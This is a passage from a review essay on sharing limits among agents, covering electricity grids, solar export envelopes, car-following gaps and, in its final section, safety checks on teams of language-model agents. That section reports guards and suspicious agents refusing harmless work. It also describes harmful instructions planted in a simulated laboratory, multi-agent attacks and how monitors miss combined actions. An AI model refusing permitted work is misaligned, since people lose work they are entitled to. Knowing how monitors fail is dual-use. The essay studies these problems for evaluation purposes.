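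*Iterative Risk Allocation* (Ono and Williams, 2008) finds such transfers automatically. The method makes a plan, moves risk from constraints that don't use their full share to constraints that hold the plan back, and plans again. The previous plan is still allowed after each transfer, so the new plan is never worse. Ono and Williams later used a market to extend the method to teams. Each agent states how much risk it would use at a given price, and the price rises when the total exceeds the team's limit and falls when the total is below it. Agents need to know only the price, not one another's plans.

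### One price for a shared electricity limit

*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) uses a price to share the capacity of an electricity grid among buildings. Each building has solar panels, a battery and an agent that decides how much energy to draw and how much demand to postpone. The agents try to minimise electricity bills, but the buildings' average combined draw must stay below 27% of peak demand. Each building must also eventually meet all its demand.

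The researchers first train each agent to respond to any price λ for using shared capacity. The agent's reward is

−(electricity bill) − λ × (energy drawn from the grid).

A higher price λ makes the agent rely more on its battery or wait. During operation, every agent keeps its own copy of the price, raising it when its building draws more than an equal share of the limit and lowering it when the building draws less. It then moves its price slightly towards the average of its neighbours' prices.

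If neighbours don't average their prices, each building has to stay within an equal share of the limit. Two of the seven buildings had twice the demand of the others, so each accounted for 22% of demand but had only 14% of the limit. Their prices climbed to the maximum and stayed there. Together, the buildings met the grid limit, but only by postponing more and more demand. When neighbours averaged their prices, all seven settled on nearly the same price, and the buildings with higher demand could use more than an equal share.

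Amaya-Corredor and colleagues compared the separate agents with a central coordinator that set a single price from the team's true total. Over ten paired runs of 3,000 hours, the separate agents paid 0.086% ± 0.075% more, or about $749 on a bill of $872,000. Both versions stayed within the grid limit in every run.

The gap is so small partly because one building's actions don't change another's battery or demand. Each building's agent only needs to account for how scarce grid power is, and a price conveys that in one number. The agents also exchange this number with their neighbours at every step. Finally, the limit applies to the long-run average, so a building can make up for drawing too much in one hour by drawing less later, which gives the price time to adjust.

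The test was also fairly easy. Both versions left about 5% of the permitted energy unused. Their prices settled at different levels, 1.49 for the separate agents and 2.11 for the coordinator, but total grid use was almost identical, so the outcome evidently did not depend on the exact price. The central coordinator set only the price, and each building still made its own decisions with the same trained policy. A planner that controlled every battery might do better than either version, so 0.086% is the loss from agreeing on a price through neighbours, not the full optimality gap.

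A price also differs from a safety check because it discourages heavy use without forbidding it. If a cable burns out after a minute of overload, keeping its average monthly load low won't protect it. The researchers say their theory doesn't cover robots that share a workspace, because one robot's movement changes what the others can do.

Setting the penalty in advance would be difficult. In a separate test, the researchers trained agents with 414 fixed combinations of two penalties, one for grid use and one for unmet demand. Only seven combinations kept grid use within the limit without letting unmet demand grow. The method with averaging also worked with 1,000 agents, but it was compared with the central coordinator on only seven agents.

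### Maintaining machines without a central planner

Buildings can coordinate through a single price because each needs little information about the others. Maintenance teams may need more, because if a system has a spare pump, whether one pump needs repair depends on the condition of the other. Bhustali and colleagues measured the loss when agents in such systems decide separately. They did not test safety checks, and their agents could take any action, with a penalty if the system failed.

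As a formula, their price of decentralization is

Δ<sub>dec</sub> = (C<sub>dec</sub> − C*)/C* × 100%,

where C<sub>dec</sub> is the expected cost of the separate agents' policy and C* is the cost of the best central policy. Each of four agents looks after one component, which may be undamaged, badly damaged or broken. At each step the agent can do nothing, inspect the component or repair it. Repairs cost between 30 and 90, inspections cost between 3 and 8 and may give wrong results, and a system failure costs 750.

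The researchers varied how many of the four components the system needs. Every agent has to keep its component working if the system needs all four, but if it needs only one, repairing all of them wastes money and the agents have to divide the work. The average price of decentralization rose from 0.3% when all four were necessary to 10.3% when one was enough.

The table separates the algorithms by what their agents could see and how they chose actions. It gives the extra cost of each algorithm's best training run, compared with a near-optimal central plan:

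| Components the system needs | Full information, joint choice (two algorithms) | Full information, separate choices (one algorithm) | Local information, separate choices (average of six) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0.3–0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 3 of 4 | 2.6–2.9% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| 2 of 4 | 2.2–3.7% | 4.2% | 5.9% |
| 1 of 4 | 0.8–1.0% | 6.8% | 10.9% |

Bhustali and colleagues don't separate the effect of restricted information from that of learning errors, but the table lets readers partly do so. When the system needs three components, even algorithms that choose all the actions jointly lose slightly more than the separate agents do, so learning errors could explain the separate agents' whole loss.

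When the system needs only one component, the algorithm with full information but separate choices loses 6.8% relative to the central plan. Each of its agents knows everything the central planner knows and could carry out its part of the best plan, so this loss must come from learning rather than lack of information. The best algorithm with local information loses 6.3% relative to the same plan, so the loss forced by restricted information could be anywhere from zero to 6.3%. The rest of the 10.9% average loss must be due to learning.

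Restricting agents to local information probably has some effect. The central plan uses inspections of components 1 and 2 to coordinate their repairs. The best plan with local information staggers their repairs on a fixed five-step cycle, without inspections. An agent that can't see the other component's inspection results can't use that component's good condition as a reason to skip a repair.

Some learning errors come from how the algorithms assign credit. Suppose two components have failed, repairs cost 50 and 30, and the system needs only one of them. The best plan is to repair only the cheaper one, for 30. One algorithm gives each agent's action a separate value and adds the two values. To fit the results of all four joint actions, it in effect averages over whether the other agent repairs. Doing nothing then looks dangerous to both agents, so both repair, at a total cost of 80. Telling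 one agent in advance to do the repair would solve the problem without giving either agent more information.

These percentages come from each algorithm's best result in ten training runs. The algorithm that lost 6.3% in its best run lost about 10% in its median run. Another algorithm had costs more than four times those of the central plan in two of its ten runs. The central plan may be slightly worse than the optimum, because the program that computed it reached its 48-hour limit before proving that no better plan existed. The agents with local information still did much better than a simple maintenance rule. When one component was needed, the best schedule of regular inspections and repairs cost 39% more than the central plan.

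## Deployed networks: fixed limits for households and vehicles

Most of the robots and buildings in the last section existed only in simulation, but electricity companies and carmakers already use separate checks for real homes and cars. Solar equipment in many Australian homes keeps its exports below a limit that the network company sends, and a car with adaptive cruise control keeps a chosen time gap behind the car ahead. Both work without information about what other homes or cars are about to do.

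### Export limits on a shared cable

When a home sends solar power back towards the substation, it raises the voltage along the cable. Homes at the far end usually reach the legal maximum first, and all the panels in a street peak at the same time. Network companies used to handle this with a fixed export limit for each home, low enough to keep the voltage legal in the worst hour of the year. That hour usually falls on a mild, sunny spring day, when panels produce a lot and homes use little.

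A dynamic operating envelope replaces the fixed limit with import and export limits that change with network conditions. If every home stays within its own limits, the network should stay within its voltage and current limits, whatever the combination of flows. Compliance can therefore be checked per agent, and the homes' envelopes together form a product set.

Suppose two homes share a cable, with home A near the transformer and home B at the far end. Each kilowatt that A exports raises the voltage at B by 0.5 volts, and each kilowatt that B exports raises it by 1.5 volts. The legal maximum is 253 volts, as in South Australia. If the voltage at the transformer is 242 volts, exports P<sub>A</sub> and P<sub>B</sub> are safe when

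0.5P<sub>A</sub> + 1.5P<sub>B</sub> ≤ 11.

In the worst hour of the year, the voltage at the transformer is 250 volts, which leaves room for a rise of only 3 volts. If every home has the same fixed limit, that limit must then be 1.5 kW.

Ochoa and Liu (2021), in *EDGE Project*, give formulas for two ways to set envelopes. One maximises the sum of all the homes' limits, and the other maximises a single limit that applies to every home. The table applies both to the example, with panels that can export up to 10 kW from each home:

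| Rule | Limit for A | Limit for B | Exports if both have 10 kW to spare | Exports if A has only 4 kW to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | 1.5 kW | 1.5 kW | 3 kW | 3 kW |
| Equal envelopes | 5.5 kW | 5.5 kW | 11 kW | 9.5 kW |
| Envelopes with the largest total | 10 kW | 4 kW | 14 kW | 8 kW |
| Central dispatch | none | none | 14 kW | 10 kW |

If both homes have 10 kW to spare, they can export as much under the envelopes with the largest total as under central dispatch. But if A is charging a car and has only 4 kW left to export, those envelopes still limit B to 4 kW, when it could safely export 6 kW. The two homes then export less than they would under equal envelopes, even though the equal envelopes have a smaller total. A company that knew about the car could match central dispatch by setting limits of 4 kW for A and 6 kW for B.

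The *Project Converge Final Webinar* (2024) from ARENA, Australia's renewable energy agency, describes "shaped" operating envelopes, which use data from aggregators (companies that manage the equipment of many homes) to maximise the value of that equipment. ARENA reports that shaped envelopes reduced congestion compared with ordinary ones in a trial in Canberra.

These checks are easier to design than checks on agents whose effects are hard to predict, because the physics of a cable is well understood. But common methods test the network at the homes' limits and assume that all flows within those limits are safe too, as Rhodes and Mathieu (2026) explain in *Economic Fairness of Operating Envelopes for Distributed Energy Resource Aggregations*. This assumption often holds on networks that branch without loops, but not always. Linear and non-linear models of the same network can also give significantly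 different envelopes, as De Carvalho, Capitanescu and colleagues (2026) show in *Allocation of Dynamic Operating Envelopes in Radial Distribution Networks*.

### Exports in two Australian trials

The main field evidence comes from SA Power Networks' *Flexible Exports for solar PV* (2023), which covers trials in South Australia and Victoria between 2021 and 2023. In congested parts of South Australia, customers with new solar systems could choose a fixed export limit of 1.5 kW per phase or a flexible one between 1.5 and 10 kW. Every 15 minutes, the company's software estimated the spare capacity at each of more than 75,000 transformers and divided it equally among the flexible customers connected to that transformer, without giving any home more than its solar system could use.

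According to SA Power Networks' *Flexible Exports Trial Update*, 328 customers had signed up and had on average more than doubled their exports. On average, homes could export 10 kW or their system's full capacity 99.4% of the time. The company estimates that they exported about 500 MWh more over the period it measured than they would have under the fixed limit.

Both kinds of limit are checked per agent, so the extra energy measures the benefit of updating the limits, not the gap between separate and joint checks. The 99.4% figure roughly caps that gap for systems of up to 10 kW, because central dispatch could have added exports only during the other 0.6% of the time, or about 53 hours a year. A solar system that produces the equivalent of 1,500 hours at full power each year would lose only about 3.5% of its yearly output even if all 53 hours fell in full sun and the limit was zero throughout.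 The gap was probably much smaller, because the limit rarely fell to zero outside emergencies, when a central dispatcher would also have had to cut exports.

Few homes were sharing the spare capacity during the trial. Only 36% of applicants in the eligible areas chose flexible limits, mainly because many installers did not sell compatible equipment. After the trial, when compatible equipment was widely available, this rose to about 85%. As more customers under one transformer choose flexible limits, each will get less of the spare capacity in the busiest hours. Customers also chose which type of limit to have, so those with flexible limits may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as the size of their systems.

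The result was very different for AusNet, a network company in Victoria, whose customers' limits were below the rating of their equipment about 75% of the time. AusNet recalculated limits once a week from past meter readings, using software that raised each limit in steps while checking the effect on voltage. About a third of the limits were intermediate steps, while only 12% came from a shortage of substation capacity. Voltage never exceeded the legal limit where homes connect to the network, which suggests, according to the trial report, that the method could be less cautious. Much of the lost capacity therefore seems to come from slow updates, and a central dispatcher using the same weekly data would face a similar problem. Customers still gained, because they could export an average of 2.93 kW in daylight and many of them could otherwise have exported nothing.

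Modelling supports using recent information to set limits. *Dynamic Operating Envelopes*, from Australia's energy market operator (AEMO), summarises a University of Melbourne study in which limits set 30 minutes ahead worked better than limits set earlier in the day or the day before. Mishra (2026), in *Prosumer-Centric Flexible Dynamic Operating Envelopes for Low-Voltage Distribution Networks*, modelled an Australian network and reduced needless curtailment by leaving some flexibility in the limits for forecasting errors.

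A larger trial in South Australia included batteries as well as panels. Solar Choice's *Flexible rooftop solar exports could be a reality next year* reports that flexible limits raised the combined export capacity of about 1,000 homes from 5 MW to an average of 6 to 8 MW during solar hours. Capacity therefore rose by 20% to 60%, though energy sold may not have risen by the same proportion.

None of these trials tested central dispatch. *SecuLEx* (2025) compares it directly with fixed envelopes, but only in a worked example with a handful of customers, who try to send 69 kW through a transformer that can carry 60 kW. A central controller acts only when congestion occurs and has to remove only the 9 kW overload. Envelopes that the company fixes in advance may cut exports by more. *SecuLEx* proposes a market in which customers exchange parts of their limits, much as the database servers described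 earlier transferred spending rights.

### The price of equal limits

South Australia gives equal limits to homes on the same transformer. In the two-home example, this reduces the total exports the company can permit from 14 kW to 11 kW, because each kilowatt from the far home uses three times as much of the available voltage rise as a kilowatt from the near one.

The loss can be much larger. Rhodes and Mathieu modelled a network with 55 connection points besides the substation and enough solar capacity to overload it. Four rules gave these totals, in the units of their model:

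| Rule | Total permitted exports | Loss against the largest total |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 22.43 | 0% |
| Proportional fairness | 15.68 | 30% |
| Largest possible minimum, then largest total | 12.56 | 44% |
| Equal limits | 11.82 | 47% |

Proportional fairness maximises the sum of the logarithms of the limits, so it never cuts anyone to zero, but it still gives more to homes that use less of the network's capacity. Under the rule that gave the largest total, most points far from the substation could export nothing. Rhodes and Mathieu had modified the network to create congestion and placed customers with about ten times the usual capacity near the substation, so equal limits reduce the total unusually sharply. *Coordinated Dynamic Operating Envelopes for Network-Admissible Flexibility at the Grid Edge* (2026) uses another model, in which moving from the loosest fairness setting quoted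 to the strictest shrank the average envelope by only about 14%.

Every rule in the table still produces separate limits, so these losses come from the choice of product set. The University of Melbourne's *Fairness in Dynamic Operating Envelope Objective Functions* (2023) tested six rules on models of a city, a suburban and a regional network. Fairness requirements generally reduced technical and economic performance, and the reduction could grow as more homes installed equipment. On the regional network, one rule intended to be fair, which cuts every home's capacity by the same number of kilowatts, reduced total capacity so much that it also scored worse on fairness. The paper recommends maximising exports by default.

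Rhodes and Mathieu also suggest that an aggregator could use the limits with the largest total and share the income more fairly among its homes. One of their formulas pays each home for the export capacity it would have under equal limits, then divides the surplus in proportion to the limits actually in force. In the two-home example, the surplus is 14 − 11 = 3 kW. The aggregator pays home A for 5.5 + 3 × 10/14 = 7.6 kW and home B for 5.5 + 3 × 4/14 = 6.4 kW, so both do better than under equal limits. However, money is a poor substitute for some services. If the limit applies to imports, a household may be unable to run its air conditioning for a while.

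### Faults and rule-breaking

The trials also tested the limits under conditions that simulations often leave out. On 23 December 2022, an incorrect weather reading stopped the South Australian software from calculating limits. About an hour later, homes without special settings fell back to a 1.5 kW limit. The fault prevented some exports but did not let the homes overload the network. The company planned to let homes wait four hours instead of 30 minutes before falling back. This would allow more exports during short outages, but homes would be relying on older information.

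In November 2022, the power link between South Australia and Victoria failed for about a week, so South Australia could not send Victoria its surplus power. Operators overrode the usual limits and set flexible customers' exports to zero on three days. They also raised the voltage at substations to make other rooftop systems produce less, which caused many high voltage readings. Outside that week, the trial recorded only 20 readings above the company's threshold in homes whose exports were not restricted at the time. Separate limits worked well on ordinary days, but the emergency required a central operator who could change them all at once.

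Limits also need enforcement. The trial report notes that some installers in Victoria ignored fixed limits and let customers export at full power, and SA Power Networks found flexible installations that did not comply. Some customers responded legally, such as by buying a larger solar system once the maximum rose to 10 kW. But an inverter, the device that controls a solar system's output, does not search for ways around its limit. The trials therefore show little about how well separate limits would work on agents that do search for ways around them.

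### How close cars can follow

On a road, the main safety limit is the distance to the car ahead. Suppose both cars are travelling at v metres per second, and the follower starts to brake after a delay of τ seconds and slows by b<sub>F</sub> metres per second every second. If it can assume nothing about the car ahead, it must be able to stop even if that car hits an obstacle and stops dead. It therefore needs a gap of

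vτ + v²/(2b<sub>F</sub>).

If the car ahead brakes no harder than b<sub>L</sub>, it travels another v²/(2b<sub>L</sub>) before it stops. As long as b<sub>L</sub> is at least b<sub>F</sub>, the follower then needs only

vτ + v²/(2b<sub>F</sub>) − v²/(2b<sub>L</sub>).

The table applies these formulas at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a follower that can brake at 6 metres per second squared. The last column assumes a steady stream of cars, each 4.7 metres long:

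| What the follower can rely on | Delay | Gap needed | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the car ahead may stop dead | 0.5 s | 90 m | 1,140 |
| The car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² at most | 0.5 s | 34 m | 2,810 |
| The same, plus a radio warning | 0.1 s | 22 m | 4,080 |
| A promise to brake at 6 m/s² at most, plus a radio warning | 0.1 s | 3 m | 14,000 |

Radio reduces the delay, but the follower gains more from knowing how hard the car ahead can brake. The promise in the last row is a contract like those in the simulated platoon. However, a car that gives up its hardest braking may hit something it could have avoided. The 3-metre gap also makes no allowance for wet patches or worn brakes, so 14,000 cars an hour is the formula's limit and not a realistic target.

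Human drivers follow each other more closely than the strictest rule allows. Traffic engineers usually put the capacity of a manually driven lane at about 2,200 cars per hour, nearly twice what 90-metre gaps would allow. Drivers in dense traffic therefore rely on the car ahead not stopping dead, and pile-ups can happen when it does. The per-agent checks on today's roads are not sound, and making them sound would cut the capacity of a busy lane by about half.

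### Measured gaps and simulated lanes

Adaptive cruise control measures the distance to the car ahead and keeps a time gap that the driver selects. Cooperative adaptive cruise control adds a radio link between cars so the following car can respond faster. *Development and Evaluation of Selected Mobility Applications for VII* (Shladover, Lu and colleagues, 2011) uses the time gaps chosen by 16 members of the public who had driven with both systems on real roads. They chose gaps of 1.1 to 2.2 seconds with the ordinary system, averaging about 1.5, and 0.6 to 1.1 seconds with the cooperative one, averaging about 0.7.

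The researchers then fed these choices into a simulation of a straight, single-lane motorway:

| Traffic | Where the gaps come from | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| All manual | set to match the usual capacity | 2,200 (assumed) |
| Manual mixed with ordinary adaptive cruise control | drivers' choices on the road | 2,031–2,101 (simulated) |
| All cooperative adaptive cruise control | drivers' choices on the road | 3,970 (simulated) |

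Only the time gaps between cars were measured, and the capacities follow almost directly from them. A gap of 0.7 seconds plus the time a car takes to travel its own length at the simulated speed limit gives about 4,250 cars per hour, before any disturbances. The result therefore depends on whether those 16 drivers are typical. They also chose gaps that felt comfortable, which may not be safe in an emergency.

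The simulated road had no lane changes either. *Influence of CAV Clustering Strategies on Mixed Traffic Flow Characteristics* (2020) warns that single-lane simulations tend to overstate the benefits of cooperative cruise control because they leave out lane changes.

Newer experiments have tested ordinary adaptive cruise control in cars on sale to the public. In *Fundamental Diagrams of Commercial Adaptive Cruise Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that at the shortest setting, the cars followed closely enough for a lane to carry more than 3,500 cars per hour in steady traffic. They calculated this figure from measured spacing and speed rather than by counting cars on a full lane. At that setting, changes in traffic travelled backwards along the line at about 100 km/h, much faster than human drivers are used to. In jams, the cars could leave larger gaps than human drivers do.

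Steady traffic is also a favourable case. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* analysed more than 1,200 miles of driving in seven car models from 2018. A line of cars is string stable if a small change in speed at the front shrinks as it passes from car to car. The paper fitted mathematical models to the data and found that all seven systems were unstable, so light braking at the front could grow into hard braking further back. *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control* (2026) cites field experiments in which commercial systems tended to keep larger gaps than human drivers, which reduces how many cars a road can carry.

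Together, the road experiments suggest that the driver's choice of setting can affect capacity as much as the radio link does. The difference between 2,100 and 3,970 cars per hour is therefore only a rough measure of the capacity lost to separate checking, because some of it reflects how closely drivers are willing to follow and because none of these studies observed a real lane full of cooperating cars.

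### When only some cars can cooperate

A car with cooperative cruise control can use the shorter gap only if the car ahead sends it information. If half the cars have the system and are randomly mixed with the rest, only a quarter of all cars both have it and follow another car that does. In the simulation by Shladover and colleagues, a lane with half cooperative and half ordinary adaptive cruise control carried 2,365 cars per hour, far below the midpoint between the flows for all-ordinary and all-cooperative lanes.

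Putting a cheap transmitter in manually driven cars recovers some of the difference. When the other half of the cars were manually driven but broadcast their position and speed, the simulated lane carried 2,685 cars per hour. Their drivers did not have to follow more closely or guarantee how they would brake, since the gain came entirely from the cooperative cars behind them. Cooperative cars can also be grouped together. Xiao, Wang and van Arem (2020), in *Traffic Flow Impacts of Converting an HOV Lane*, study turning a carpool lane into one reserved for cooperative cars, because the benefits are marginal when only a few such cars are scattered through ordinary traffic.

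## Teams of language-model agents: benign work lost to per-agent oversight

A network company can use the physics of the cable to calculate how much power each home may export. Nobody has equivalent formulas for a team of language-model agents, whose actions are messages, database queries and edits, so the check on each agent is usually a judgement. That judgement may come from a guardrail, a separate program or model that inspects the agent's messages and tool calls, or from the agent itself, if its instructions tell it to refuse suspicious requests. Either can refuse harmless work because it sees only one agent's part of it, or because it misjudges what it sees. Most experiments don't separate these two causes.

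### Two errors in approving agents one at a time

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that safety is not compositional, meaning that agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. Their proof uses a family of senders and a family of receivers. Sender k only sends the number k. Receiver k runs a dangerous program if the number k arrives, and otherwise stops. Each agent is safe alone because senders run nothing and receivers get no message. A sender and a receiver are unsafe together exactly when their numbers match.

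Suppose a regulator wants a list of approved agents such that a pair is safe if and only if both of its members are on the list. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so all four must be on the list. But sender 1 and receiver 1 are dangerous together, so no such list exists.

A regulator who approves agents individually must either allow some dangerous pairs or exclude some safe ones. Listing every agent that is harmless alone allows all the matching pairs, which are the dangerous ones. A sound list, meaning one that allows no matching pair, must leave out sender k or receiver k for every k, which also excludes many safe pairs. The list allows every combination of an approved sender and an approved receiver. With ten senders and ten receivers, 90 of the 100 pairs are safe, and the best sound list keeps five senders and five receivers with different numbers,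 allowing 25 pairs, or 28% of the safe ones. With a hundred of each, only 1% of pairs are dangerous, but the best sound list keeps only 2,500 of the 9,900 safe pairs. A joint check that compares the sender's number with the receiver's would keep every safe pair.

Franco and Gershenson also describe dangers that no single agent's monitor could detect. One agent runs a harmless program and passes the output to a second agent, which runs another harmless program, but together the two programs do what a dangerous program would do. A monitor that read every agent's context would face the same problem as a monitor for one agent, but they point out that the agents may belong to different parties, each with its own safety mechanisms.

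Even a monitor that sees everything cannot be perfect. If agents have unlimited time or memory, no algorithm can decide in general whether they will ever run a dangerous program. An algorithm exists for finite agents, but if each of n agents can be in N situations, it may have to follow the team for N<sup>n</sup> steps. A joint check that real teams could use therefore also makes mistakes, and a fair comparison with per-agent checks has to count them.

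Ordinary hand-offs can cause the first kind of error even when no agent is malicious. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, give the example of a coding team that is not allowed to delete files outside the login module. One agent summarises the task for another as "clean up irrelevant files", and the second deletes something it should have kept, even though each agent followed the instructions it had.

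Li and colleagues propose attaching the rule to the task as a signed record with a scope and an expiry date, and checking every critical action against the current record. Like a contract, the record gives each agent's check a shared basis across the team. If the system can't predict what an action will do, they recommend repairing the action, trying it in a sandbox or escalating it. How much harmless work this would hold up depends on how often the system can't predict an action's effects.

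### Harmless answers that combine

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, measured both errors in teams that answer questions. Each agent holds one table, such as a list matching customer numbers to names or purchases, and no table is sensitive by itself. An asker questions the agents in turn and combines their answers. The 119 test scenarios include both harmless combinations and sensitive ones, which may reveal something about a customer's health.

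The agents face a version of the rule that at most k of n agents may act. For example, three agents might each hold one table, of names, purchases or insurance claims. Working out a private fact takes all three tables, while listing the people to warn about a faulty product takes only names and purchases. If the agents don't know what the others have answered, one of them must always refuse, and every harmless combination that needs its table is lost. If they know what the asker has already learned, an agent has to refuse only when its answer would give the asker the last of the three tables.

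Patil and colleagues compared several ways for the agents to decide. The table gives the share of harmless scenarios in which the asker got the right answer, followed by the share of sensitive scenarios in which the asker failed:

| How the agents decide | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief reasoning about their own table | 69% / 31% | 66% / 34% | 64% / 71% |
| The same, with a list of sensitive combinations | 76% / 36% | 67% / 34% | 64% / 76% |
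| The same, with the list and past queries | 64% / 30% | 74% / 39% | 64% / 92% |
| Each agent reasons about the asker's intent | 57% / 89% | 53% / 97% | 62% / 94% |
| One agent votes several times | 57% / 97% | 61% / 93% | 66% / 81% |
| All agents share their histories and vote | 70% / 87% | 70% / 90% | 66% / 88% |

With brief reasoning, Qwen and Gemini let most of the sensitive combinations through. GPT-5 blocked 71% to 92% of them under the same three methods, so protection is not always weak when agents decide separately.

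About a third of the harmless scenarios failed even when the agents had no list of sensitive combinations. Those failures probably have little to do with oversight, so the success rate of agents that reasoned briefly about their own table is a better baseline than 100%. When agents reasoned separately about the asker's intent, their success rate on harmless work was below that baseline by 12 percentage points with Qwen, 13 with Gemini and 2 with GPT-5. Teams that shared their histories scored 1 to 4 points above the baseline, which could easily be chance.

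These differences are based on fairly few cases. Several of the published percentages don't match any whole number of scenarios out of 119, so some scenarios were evidently left out, and the methods may not have been tested on exactly the same ones. If each figure comes from about 100 scenarios, sharing beat separate reasoning about intent by roughly two standard errors with Qwen and with Gemini, and by less than one with GPT-5.

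Sharing histories likely helped because agents that can see the whole series of questions are better at telling a harmless series from a dangerous one. It did not make the vote more lenient, because a single agent's vote was enough to block an answer. In one scenario about employees' travel, agents that reasoned separately blocked the second, third and fourth questions. Agents that shared their histories allowed the second and blocked only the third and fourth, which was enough to prevent the full inference.

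But the agents in this comparison both share information and vote, so it doesn't isolate the effect of sharing. The row in which one agent votes several times partly separates the two effects. A single vote still blocks the answer there, but the agent can't see its teammates' histories. Compared with that row, sharing raised Gemini's harmless success by 9 points and lowered its blocking by 3. With GPT-5, sharing raised blocking by 7 points and barely changed harmless success. Both results improve the trade-off. With Qwen, harmless success rose by 13 points but blocking fell by 11, so those agents may just have become more permissive.

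GPT-5 gained least from sharing, perhaps because a stronger model is better at predicting what the other answers might add up to. If so, the loss from separate judgement will shrink as models improve. Some loss may remain, because even a perfect reasoner can't tell from its own conversation whether a teammate has already answered.

Small rates of false refusal compound when a task depends on several agents. Suppose a harmless task needs three answers, and each agent refuses independently of the others. An extra 7% chance of refusal per question is enough to explain Gemini's drop from 66% to 53%. At the same rate, only 11% of tasks with thirty checked steps would finish without a false refusal. Real agents can rephrase a question or find another route, so this overstates the damage, but a refusal rate that seems tolerable in a three-step test may still cause many long projects to fail.

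### Agents that distrust unusual requests

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) tested how much cooperation agents lose when they become more suspicious. The experiments used a simulated chemistry laboratory in which seven agents have different jobs and coordinate by message. In each run, one agent receives a harmful instruction, and the researchers record whether the laboratory carries it out.

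The study compared two kinds of defence that act on each agent separately. Safety instructions tell the agent to beware of suspicious messages. "Vaccines" add to the agent's history a false memory of handling a harmful request safely. Each kind has a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, in which it also warns its teammates or tries to stop the message from spreading.

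To measure lost cooperation, the researchers gave the agents requests that were odd but harmless, and counted how many they accepted. The averages cover five models:

| Defence | Runs without the harmful outcome | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccines | 83.3% | 87.5% |
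| Active vaccines | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions reduced acceptance of harmless requests by 30% to 40%, while the vaccines did not reduce it. The difference was largest for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. With instructions, it prevented the harmful outcome in every run but accepted only 17% to 26% of harmless requests. With a passive vaccine, it also prevented every harmful outcome, and it accepted 92% of harmless requests, the same as with no defence.

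So most of this "security tax" comes from poorly calibrated suspicion, not from checking each agent separately. Every defence in the table is a per-agent check, and all of them leave the agent knowing equally little about what its teammates are doing. The vaccines were not reliable everywhere, however. GPT-4o mini, the smallest model, prevented the harmful outcome in half of its runs with or without the passive one.

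Acceptance of odd requests is also only a proxy for teamwork, as Peigné and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that refuses a strange request might still do all its normal work, or it might stop the whole project by refusing one unusual but essential step. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The more durable finding is that two defences can protect equally well but reduce cooperation by very different amounts, which a test of protection alone would miss.

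### Rules for the whole team

Some newer guardrails check each agent and also apply rules to the team. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) combines two layers. The local layer inspects each agent's inputs and outputs, such as user requests, tool calls and tool results. The system layer holds a charter for each agent, which sets out its role, the kinds of message it may send and receive, and the capabilities it may use. A central component decides which agents may contact each other and checks every message against the sender's and receiver's charters. If it finds a violation, it can block the message, ask the user to confirm it, or send the agent feedback so that the agent can correct itself.

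The charters work more like contracts than like a joint check. The central component can see all the traffic, but it checks each message mainly against rules written in advance for the two agents involved. It does not test the whole team's planned actions together.

Kachuee and colleagues tested the system with three models on six benchmarks, four of them multi-agent. The share of attacks that succeeded fell by between 72% and 86%. Completion of harmless tasks fell from 50.0% to 48.4% with GPT-5.6-Terra, from 50.7% to 50.2% with Muse-Glimmer-30B, and from 59.0% to 58.4% with Grok-4.3. All three drops are within the margin of error. On the multi-agent benchmarks, the average losses, weighted by number of tasks, were between 0.4 and 1.4 percentage points.

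Other guards cause a much greater loss of benign work. The table compares results for GPT-5.6-Terra. FIDES hides untrusted data from the planning agent, ToolSafe mainly checks tool calls, and the two versions of AgentDoG judge the record of an agent's steps. The third column covers a team that queries a database and emails the results, and the fourth covers a single agent that answers questions using a search tool.

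| Guard | Harmless tasks completed, all benchmarks | Database and email team | Single agent with search | Successful attacks, all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 65.2% | 81.3% | 27.1% |
| MAS-Guard | 48.4% | 61.6% | 80.7% | 4.8% |
| FIDES | 43.3% | 63.4% | 49.1% | 8.2% |
| ToolSafe | 40.5% | 40.4% | 71.1% | 10.6% |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 37.7% | 31.0% | 78.6% | 19.1% |
| AgentDoG | 25.5% | 18.6% | 34.9% | 13.0% |

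A guard that judges a message without its context can stop a harmless task from being completed. In one example, a user asked for the departments of five employees and authorised an email with the answer. AgentDoG-1.5 allowed the database query but blocked the internal message that carried the result, so the email agent sent a note saying the data were not available. MAS-Guard let the message through because the table was public, the message contained only the requested fields and the recipient was the one the user had named.

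The single-agent column helps separate this problem from plain misjudgement, since an agent without teammates can't suffer from separate checking. The older AgentDoG cut that agent's success by more than half, so it misjudges harmless work even without a team. AgentDoG-1.5 barely reduced the single agent's success but cut the database and email team's completed tasks by more than half, and the same happened with the other two models. This looks like a loss from missing team context, though the number of agents can't fully explain it, because AgentDoG-1.5 caused no loss on another multi-agent benchmark and an 11-point loss on a different single-agent one.

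The small loss under MAS-Guard is also partly due to how well its rules fitted the tasks. An AI coding assistant wrote the charters from each benchmark's documentation and sample tasks. For one benchmark, the system filled in new rules for every case from that case's own list of permitted and forbidden data. This is close to a designer knowing the best plan in advance, in which case separate permissions lose little or nothing. A company whose agents handle unforeseen requests could not write such exact charters. The agents' low base rate of success also hides some of the loss, because blocking a task they would have failed anyway doesn't affect the score.

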